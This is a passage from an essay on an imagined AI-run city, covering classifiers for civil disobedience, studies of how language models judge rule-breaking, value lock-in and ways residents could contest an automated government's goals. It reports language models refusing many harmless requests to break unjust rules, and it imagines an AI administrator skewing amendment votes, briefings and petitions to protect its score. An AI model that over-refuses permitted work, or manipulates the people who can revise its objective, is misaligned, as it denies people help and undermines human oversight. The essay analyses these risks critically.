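Even a fairly accurate classifier would produce a misleading log, because most lawbreaking has nothing to do with protest. Suppose Lowmere records 10,000 violations in a year and 1% of them, or 100, are civil disobedience. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 will produce 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its reports will be correct. For half to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

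The log could still be useful, since reading 585 cases is much easier than reading 10,000. If flagged people receive the usual punishment, a false report wastes little more than a reader's time. False reports would be a bigger problem if the city gave flagged people lighter sentences, because most of those who benefited would be ordinary lawbreakers.

Genuine protests also tend to cluster around particular rules. Suppose 500 of the violations, including 80 of the 100 protests, are breaches of the curfew. The classifier would flag 72 of those protests and 21 other curfew violations, so 77% of its curfew reports would be genuine, a pattern officials would easily notice. The other 20 protests would be scattered among 9,500 violations of other rules. The classifier would flag 18 of them along with 474 ordinary violations, so less than 4% of those reports would be genuine. The log would therefore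 be more useful for recognizing movements that had already attracted followers than for recognizing the first few people to object to a rule.

### How language models judge rule-breaking

A language model could read what protesters write and assess whether the rule deserves to be obeyed. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested something close to this in *Blind Refusal*. They used an AI model to generate 1,290 fictional requests for help breaking rules, then gave them to 18 model versions from seven families. Some requests involved fair and sensible rules. In others, the rule had a clear defect, such as discriminating against families or coming from a body with no right to make it, or the person had a good reason to break it. In one request, a journalist wanted to get round an authoritarian government's censorship.

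The models refused 75.4% of requests involving a defective rule or a good reason to break one. They refused 59.6% of such requests even when no dangerous information was involved, though caution about dangerous information could explain much of the overall rate. They were least helpful when the rule was sound but the person had a good reason to break it, and these cases included civil disobedience.

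An administrator would need to recognise unjust rules even if it never helped anyone break them, and the models were better at recognising such rules than at helping. They considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases where it was open to challenge, compared with 4.5% of cases with a fair rule. More than half of their refusals in the first group came after they had considered this question. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests in that group, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair rules, so it was more permissive but not especially discerning. Pattison and colleagues thought Gemini and Claude models did best.

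These rates would not be good enough for an automated reform log. If 1% of Lowmere's 10,000 violations were of unjust rules, a model with these rates would raise the question about 503 times, and the rule would be unjust in about 11% of those cases. The comparison is rough because raising the question is not the same as condemning the rule. The models also date from early 2026 and nobody had asked them to assess the rules, so a newer model with that instruction would probably do better.

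### Learning from a society that is wrong

The more serious worry is that a machine trained on a society's writing will absorb its moral mistakes. Some researchers now train models only on old text, which gives a rough idea of the views an AI administrator built in the past might have absorbed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with the period's stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a demographic study and made up the numbers.

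A model called Talkie, trained on English text from before 1930, gives similar though less direct evidence. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it judge situations taken from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. They asked 240 people to predict the verdicts of either Talkie or a modern model. Among those who predicted Talkie's verdicts, the rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who predicted the modern model's, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's verdicts were apparently worse than people had expected of the period. But Yakura and colleagues caution that a model's answers don't establish what people then believed, and that the two models also differed in ability and style.

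Old text contains dissenting arguments too. A model trained on everything printed in English by 1780 could probably have reproduced some Quaker attacks on slavery when prompted. But its training data would have included far more writing by people who took slavery for granted, and very little by anyone enslaved.

The philosopher van Grunsven argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026) that moral progress partly consists of learning to see certain people as individuals with rich lives that matter. Disabled Americans, for example, crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to make others see them as people with a claim on public space. A judge who meets a defendant may notice something no rule anticipated. An AI system works from data about the person, and if it learns from past rulings, it will tend to repeat them, which van Grunsven calls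 "algorithmic conservatism". Human judges follow precedent too, but they can overturn it, their views change as they age, and younger judges eventually replace them. If nobody in the system could be moved by a public protest, people would have less reason to hold one.

Human judges often fail to see people properly too. Van Grunsven acknowledges that employers won 92% of court cases in the decade after a law required them to accommodate disabled workers. The argument that only living beings can perceive others in this way also depends on a contested theory of the mind. The point about turnover is stronger, because courts and police forces contain people who disagree, whereas an administrator running thousands of copies of one model would make the same mistake everywhere. Developers could replace the model far more often than judges retire, but a new model trained on the same society's opinions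 might not be any better.

### Teaching a machine how morals change

One response is to train a system on how values have changed, as well as on what people value now. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt using text from 1221 to 2022. It further trained modern language models on each century's writing, producing 18 models that stood in for people of nine centuries. It then tested whether a system learning from one century after another could follow changes in values, predict later ones, and avoid holding people back when its answers influenced them.

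Some of the methods Qiu and colleagues tried retrained the system on each century's preferences, while others extended the recent trend into the future. A method that made no forecast got the best score for predicting later values, by a small margin. They call the results exploratory and say their century models had limited ability to reflect historical trends. Nearly all the text was in English, and the models may have kept modern views from their original training.

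The main problem with the test is that it counts values as progress if they resemble those of later centuries, and better data would not solve this. A system trained in the American South in 1900 could have detected that white rule had been hardening since 1877 and predicted more of it. If accurate, that prediction would have counted as moral foresight.

### When people and machines confirm each other's views

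An administrator that kept learning from the public would also influence what the public thought. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each gather evidence about some unknown quantity and consult the same AI system. The system learns from their beliefs and reports a summary, which each person treats as independent evidence even though it partly repeats their own opinion. The group converges on a false belief if

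(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N is the number of people plus the AI system, λ₁ is how much the system trusts each person's reported belief, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the system's. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as equal to one's own. With 100 people, anything above 0.1 on both sides is enough. Below the threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages tended to become less varied after new versions arrived. But over the whole period, variety rose among people using GPT-3.5 and fell among people using GPT-4. The researchers call these findings preliminary and do not rule out other causes.

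Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that pull people back towards the values they used to hold. If conditions change at a steady speed, a person's values lag behind those that suit the conditions by

(α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 times the speed of change, compared with 20 times for someone without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts it to 24.

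This is a good argument for keeping an administrator's picture of public values up to date. But the model defines the best values as those that suit current conditions, so an abolitionist in a prosperous slave society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that such values are morally right, and they note that resisting social pressure can be morally necessary.

### Whether ethical reasoning is enough

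A defender of AI government can reply that a capable model does not simply average the opinions in its training data. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people can progress from following conventions to reasoning from universal principles. The paper accepts that a language model may choose wrongly, but points out that its human users may too.

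This reply has considerable merit. Today's models are trained on Frederick Douglass's writings as well as those of slaveholders, and they can explain why the usual excuses for slavery were bad. They could compare those excuses with the ones people now make for a curfew on migrants. A model also does not profit from slavery, so it lacks the motive that Anderson thinks distorted slaveholders' judgment, although the government or company training it may have motives of its own.

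It is much easier to criticise a norm that many people already doubt than one that nearly everyone accepts. *Blind Refusal* included only cases in which a moderate, impartial person would immediately see that the rule was unjust or that breaking it was justified. In Britain in 1770, the same filter would probably have excluded slavery, because many people who considered themselves moderate would have defended it. Good results on such a test therefore show that a model can apply the moral views of its time, but they reveal little about whether it could recognise where those views are wrong.

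Researchers could test this more directly with a model trained only on text from before 1780. They could show it the Quakers' case against the slave trade and the anti-Catholic rioters' case for repealing the 1778 act, and ask which minority was right. A model that backed both would just be easy to persuade. If it consistently sided with the Quakers and rejected causes like the rioters', that would be the best evidence yet that a machine can recognise a justified minority before society does. The model would have to be much more capable than the small ones trained on old text so far, and there may not be enough writing from before 1780 to train it.

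An administrator bound by a fixed formula like Lowmere's would go on enforcing an injustice even if it recognised it as one. If the council let the administrator act on its own moral conclusions instead, residents would be relying on those conclusions being right.

More modestly, the machine could argue for the lawbreakers. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests that AI could act as a sparring partner for judges, pointing out where they may have failed to see someone properly. In Lowmere, it could group the year's violations by the reasons people gave and write the best case for each group. The council would then have to decide between a serious argument for the hostel residents and one for the people blocking their door.

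## How people could contest and amend an automated government's goals

Suppose Lowmere's curfew exempts night workers, and the administrator refuses an exemption to a hospital cleaner who lives in a hostel. She could challenge the decision with a payslip showing that she works nights. She could also challenge the rule by arguing that the curfew costs the city more than it saves, or the objective by arguing that a formula with no term for equal standing should not govern anybody. If she wins her exemption, the curfew still applies to everyone else in the hostel. If the city lifts the curfew because of its effect on income, the same formula may lead to another one next year.

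A government can lose many challenges to individual decisions without changing the rule behind them. In 2016 Australia automated the recovery of welfare overpayments in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, which created false debts for people whose earnings varied. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that this averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The rulings were unpublished and did not bind other cases, so the government kept demanding money for more than two years, until it conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019.

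### What European law allows

The European Union grants some of the most explicit rights against automated decisions, but nearly all of them concern individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that where the law permits such a decision, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. But Article 22 lists those safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or on consent. A government would more likely rely on a statute that authorises the automation, in which case Article 22 requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures" to protect people.

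The right under Article 22 also does not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation but does not merely rubber-stamp it. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap a little. In 2023 it interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about credit scores. In February 2025 it held that an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data.

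Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to have certain decisions explained, but not to have them changed. It covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the affected person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC asks for guidelines that would let people file a complaint if they receive no explanation.

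It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the list of postponed provisions in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not include Article 86. But the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, because of late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. For systems used in areas such as benefits, policing and migration, those rules start on 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A person who asked for an explanation today could therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

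Neither article would help residents who object to the night clinic's closure, because the closure is not a decision about any one of them. Ordinary administrative law goes further. In the United States any interested person may petition a federal agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and courts in many countries can strike down a regulation that exceeds an agency's powers. But a court reviewing whether Lowmere's curfew followed from the council's formula would find that it did. A constitutional court could reject the formula itself if the constitution already protected what the formula left out.

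### Designing systems that people can challenge

Some researchers want AI systems to be built with ways to challenge their decisions, an approach they call contestability by design. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that a right to human intervention is of little use if developers consider it only after a system is running. By then the system may not have kept the information a reviewer needs, or may offer no way to change a result. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, makes the legal case for a right to contest AI decisions and compares existing ways of disputing decisions, such as challenging a credit card charge. It calls the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated".

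Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned these ideas into a framework in 2022. It covers features of the system, including explanations, channels for requesting human review and tools for outside scrutiny. It also covers development practices, such as inviting dispute while the system is still being built. The team then made a film about an imaginary, contestable version of the camera cars that cities use to scan streets, and showed it to 17 civil servants in a large European city. The officials worried about who would turn up to represent the public, how the new channels would fit with the elected council, and whether the city had the staff to run them. The interviews were about a film, so they are better evidence of what officials expect than of what would happen.

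Experiments on contesting automated decisions mostly measure how fair the process seems. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and an explanation made people feel better informed, but human oversight had no detectable effect. This is encouraging, but such a test might give the same result even if appeals could never change a decision.

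In 2023 the private insurers that run many of America's public Medicare plans turned down 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. According to the health research group KFF, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, but a right to contest still seems to leave many wrong decisions standing because most people never use it.

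*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people also need evidence they can use against a decision, and that without it the right could become meaningless. The cleaner, for example, might need the record that led the administrator to conclude she worked days. That evidence would win her the exemption, but it has no bearing on the weights.

A system can be generous in excusing disobedience without reconsidering its rules. The design by Slavkovik and colleagues for handling disobedience keeps the rules separate from the policy on punishing breaches, so waiving a penalty never alters a rule. One advantage is that every breach stays on record. But an administrator could spend years excusing individual hostel residents for breaking a curfew, and nobody would have to ask whether the curfew should exist.

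### Ways to reopen the objective

The simplest way to make a council reconsider its formula is to let the formula expire. Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. Madison replied that regular expiry would breed faction and leave gaps in the law. Custers cites estimates that, on average, written constitutions last about 17 years, close to Jefferson's figure, and existing Dutch laws are amended every five years.

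If Lowmere's formula lapsed every five years, the council would have to vote for it again and somebody would have to defend the weights in public. This guards against inertia, but renewal can become a habit. When the US Congress expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry also puts protections at risk. Congress had to keep renewing parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protected Black voters in the South, and a hostile Congress could have let them lapse by doing nothing.

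If the clinics would close at midnight without an agreement, councillors will renew almost any formula. It would be safer to keep services running on the previous year's budget, with human officials in charge and no new restrictions, until the council adopts a formula.

Petitions let residents force a review without waiting for the expiry date. They guard against a council that would rather not discuss a subject, but a signature threshold tends to exclude the people with the least support. If a petition needs signatures from a share *t* of the population, and a share *s* of an affected group signs, the group can succeed alone only if its own share of the population, *g*, satisfies

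g × s ≥ t

With a threshold of 5% and half of those affected signing, the affected group's share of the population, g, must be at least 10% for a petition to qualify without outside help. Lowmere has 100,000 people, so a petition needs 5,000 signatures. Half of the 500 hostel residents would supply 250, and they would need 4,750 more from people the curfew does not affect.

People sometimes sign petitions against harms that don't threaten them. In 1792, Parliament received 390,000 signatures against the slave trade from people whom the trade did not threaten. But this was five years into a national campaign that the enslaved could not have started themselves.

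Alternatively, concentrated harm could trigger a review. For example, the city could be required to hold one if at least 50 people, making up at least 20% of those a rule restricts, declare that the rule takes away their liberty, their home or a tenth of their income.

| Who wants a change | People the rule restricts | Number who sign | 5% petition | Harm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostel residents, against the curfew | 500 | 250 | Fails | Succeeds |
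| Tenants, against a demolition plan | 8,000 | 4,000 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Drivers, against a speed limit | 40,000 | 6,000 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Landlords, against safety repairs | 80 | 60 | Fails | Succeeds |

A trigger that the hostel residents can use is one the landlords can use too. This does little harm if the trigger only opens a hearing, because the city can listen to the landlords and keep the rule. A small group is also easier to verify. Officials could speak to 250 hostel residents in a week, but they would struggle to find out who had written 5,000 messages. Residents without papers would need a way to sign that did not pass their names to the police.

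It is harder to decide who is affected. People who want a stricter curfew will say that crime harms them, and some will be right. The administrator cannot measure the curfew's harm with its own indices, because it would record the curfew as a small loss of income. It seems better to let people state how a rule harms them, have an independent body check the claim, and let supporters of a stricter curfew bring their own evidence to the same hearing.

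That body could also have a duty to answer dissent that arrives in other forms, such as a log of civil disobedience. Britain has a limited version for consumers. Since 2002, approved consumer groups have been able to bring a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the regulator must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. A duty to reply would have helped somewhat when the US House of Representatives set aside abolitionists' petitions unread. But the body could still reject dissenters' demands in a reasoned reply, and a government that appoints its members can choose people who will do so. The body would be harder to ignore if it could put a question directly to voters, though residents might fairly object that they hadn't elected its members.

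### Who decides on a new goal

A review needs somebody to judge it, and the council that wrote the formula has a stake in defending it. Several countries have tried citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence, argue and vote. In 2016, Ireland's parliament convened 99 citizens under a senior judge to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion, which most politicians had avoided discussing. They recommended replacing the ban, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove it. Random selection makes an assembly hard to pack, and its members do not have to worry about re-election.

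Assemblies usually depend on the government to act on their advice. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", and then weakened or dropped many of them. Random selection can also leave out small minorities. If an assembly draws 100 members at random from Lowmere, the probability that it includes no hostel resident is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it draws them from the electoral roll, and migrants are not on it, the probability is 100%. The city could reserve five seats for people living under the rule in dispute. The other 95 members would still outvote them, but would have to hear from them.

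AI companies have asked the public to help write the principles their models follow, which is closer to setting an objective. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. A small model trained on the public list did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, compared their judgments with its published rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules.

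These experiments show that ordinary people can write principles a machine can use, but they were not designed to protect dissent. The 2023 list kept statements with broad support and dropped those that divided people, such as statements on whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it left out the question the curfew raises. A government that used this method would need to publish the rejected statements and reconsider them at fixed intervals, since a later majority might want some of them. In both experiments, the company also decided what to do with the results.

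### Protecting dissenters while the argument goes on

The administrator could make protest impossible while a rule is still under review. The case for slack in enforcement suggests that, during this time, the city should enforce the rule only through penalties that a court can cancel, and not by locking doors or stopping buses. Hostel residents could then break the curfew, accept a fine and use the case as evidence. This limit on enforcement should lapse when the hearing ends, so that people cannot prolong it indefinitely by filing one claim after another. It should not cover rules against violence.

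Human officials with the power to refuse orders would provide another check. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, notes that automated orders depend less on front-line officials' cooperation, so officials have fewer chances to refuse to enforce them. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* proposes giving communities the power to refuse. Tribal governments, tenant councils and other local bodies could accept or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains, and could lawfully decline federal money tied to such tools. Individuals could refuse a system that imposed moral assumptions on them without first having to prove that it had harmed them.

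Local officials have defied national law both to protect people's rights and to deny them. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional in 1854, and a century later Virginia's governor closed schools to keep Black pupils out. A city might let officials refuse to impose a burden but not refuse to provide a service or a protection, which would allow Wisconsin's refusal and rule out Virginia's. But this rule would not have stopped the jurors who acquitted Emmett Till's killers, because they too declined to impose a burden. A safer rule would pause the case when an official refuses and send it to someone elsewhere who must give reasons for their decision, though the refusal would then lose the finality that makes a jury's refusal so powerful.

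Any of these procedures could fail if the administrator ran it. If it expected an amendment to lower its score, it would have a reason to interfere, and it could do so without breaking a rule. It could schedule the vote for a week when the buses were running unusually well, or brief the assembly only with true facts that favoured one side. It could also leave people out. Jørgensen points out that some actions are possible only because an institution recognises them. American women could not get credit cards in their own names until 1974, and before any explicit ban, governments kept many Black Americans from voting by not defining them as eligible. Signing a petition is such an action. If the software does not accept a hostel address, the residents cannot sign, and they have no rule to defy because none forbids them to sign.

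The council could bar the administrator from choosing the participants, setting the timetable, writing the question or talking to voters about it. A complete ban on AI would go too far, because a separate system whose objective does not include the score could draft statements of common ground. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, an AI system drafted such statements for small groups in Britain, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

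The bar would be hardest to apply to information, because nobody else would know as much about the city as the administrator. The administrator could publish its forecast for each proposed amendment, along with the data, so that opponents could rerun it. But no rule about the campaign could undo the way the administrator had shaped what residents were used to over the previous five years.

### Goals that are easy or hard to change

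The objective can be too easy or too hard to change. If a bare majority can amend it quickly, whoever wins an election can rewrite it to favor their allies. Requiring near-unanimity, however, can leave a moral mistake in place long after the people who made it have died.

Suppose a quarter of the amendments people propose are good. An easy procedure passes 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, while a hard procedure passes 20% and 2%. Out of 100 proposals, the easy procedure yields 15 good changes and 22.5 bad ones, and the hard procedure yields 5 good and 1.5 bad. The easy procedure is better only if a good change helps more than 2.1 times as much as a bad one harms. People in power are worst at judging how badly wrong the present goal is likely to be, and the choice between the procedures depends on that.

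History has clear cases of goals that were too hard to change. Until 1808, the American Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people and prohibited any amendment to that clause. Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. In March 1861, hoping to keep the South in the Union, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently stopped it from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified the amendment, but the Civil War made it irrelevant. In Switzerland, giving women the national vote required a referendum open only to men. Two-thirds of them voted against it in 1959, and women didn't get the vote until 1971.

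Constitutions that are easy to amend have not reliably helped excluded groups either. Alabama's constitution of 1901, which its drafters openly intended to secure white supremacy, went through more than 900 amendments. Black Alabamians regained the vote through federal action because they had no say in the state's amendments. In Switzerland, a campaign gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on a constitutional ban on building minarets, and 57.5% of voters approved it in 2009. Both cases give reason to doubt that a low threshold alone protects minorities.

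Hungary shows how lock-in can follow capture. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution, which it did about a dozen times in a year. One amendment removed a clause that required four-fifths of members to agree on how to write a new constitution. Fidesz then wrote one alone, and placed many policies in laws that later parliaments could change only with two-thirds of the votes. In Lowmere, the procedure for amending the formula should be at least as hard to change as anything the procedure protects.

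Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and found that flexible ones tended to last longer, presumably because people who cannot amend a constitution eventually replace it. But in a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal difficulty of amendment was a poor predictor of how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's past habit of amending was a better predictor. If the same holds for AI governments, a well-drafted amendment procedure that nobody has used for 30 years may give little protection, which is another argument for expiry dates.

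A city can make some amendments harder than others. Lowmere could make it easy to suspend a burden on a small group, but require two votes a year apart to impose one. Changes to who may petition or vote could be harder still. Germany goes further and prohibits amendments to a few principles, including human dignity. That seems wise for a country writing a constitution in 1949, but the result depends on who chooses the principles. American slaveholders given the same power in 1787 would probably have used it to protect their property rights. I would accept a short list of unamendable principles if it limited what the government may do to people, but I would be much more wary of one that fixed the government's goals.

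### Whether official channels would tame protest

Someone sympathetic to protest might distrust all these procedures. King's marches worked partly because Birmingham's merchants had no control over when they happened. A hearing with a form and a date causes the authorities little trouble, and people who spend two years preparing for it have less energy for anything else. Officials could also tell marchers that they should have filed a claim instead. An official channel would also strengthen the case against marchers, since Joseph Raz's argument against a right to civil disobedience applies only where people can take part in politics lawfully.

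Official channels can be a poor substitute for protest. China's petition system has not spared petitioners from detention, and Birmingham had a procedure for parade permits but refused them to civil rights marchers. Still, the movements that succeeded usually had some official body that could grant what they wanted. In Montgomery, the bus boycotters had a court. Without it, they would have depended entirely on the city's willingness to give in, much as hostel residents do if they can march but cannot amend the formula.

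People also tend to find ways around the limits that governments set. Jørgensen describes the demonstrators in China who held up blank sheets of paper in 2022 because writing anything on them could have brought punishment. Online, supporters got past the censors by posting long strings of the words for "good", "yes" and "correct". These tactics are somewhat reassuring, but they depend on people still being able to gather and post. An AI administrator could keep protesters from gathering by closing the square or cancelling the trains.

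The best reply is to keep the channels without interfering with protest outside them. Raz's argument would apply only to the extent that the channels worked. The city could check this by counting how many groups with under 1% of the population had ever obtained a change to a rule or to the formula, and how long they had waited. If hostel residents kept marching after the city refused three well-supported claims, that would be evidence against the claims procedure as well as the curfew. The council should therefore not raise the penalty for marching when it opens the petitions office.
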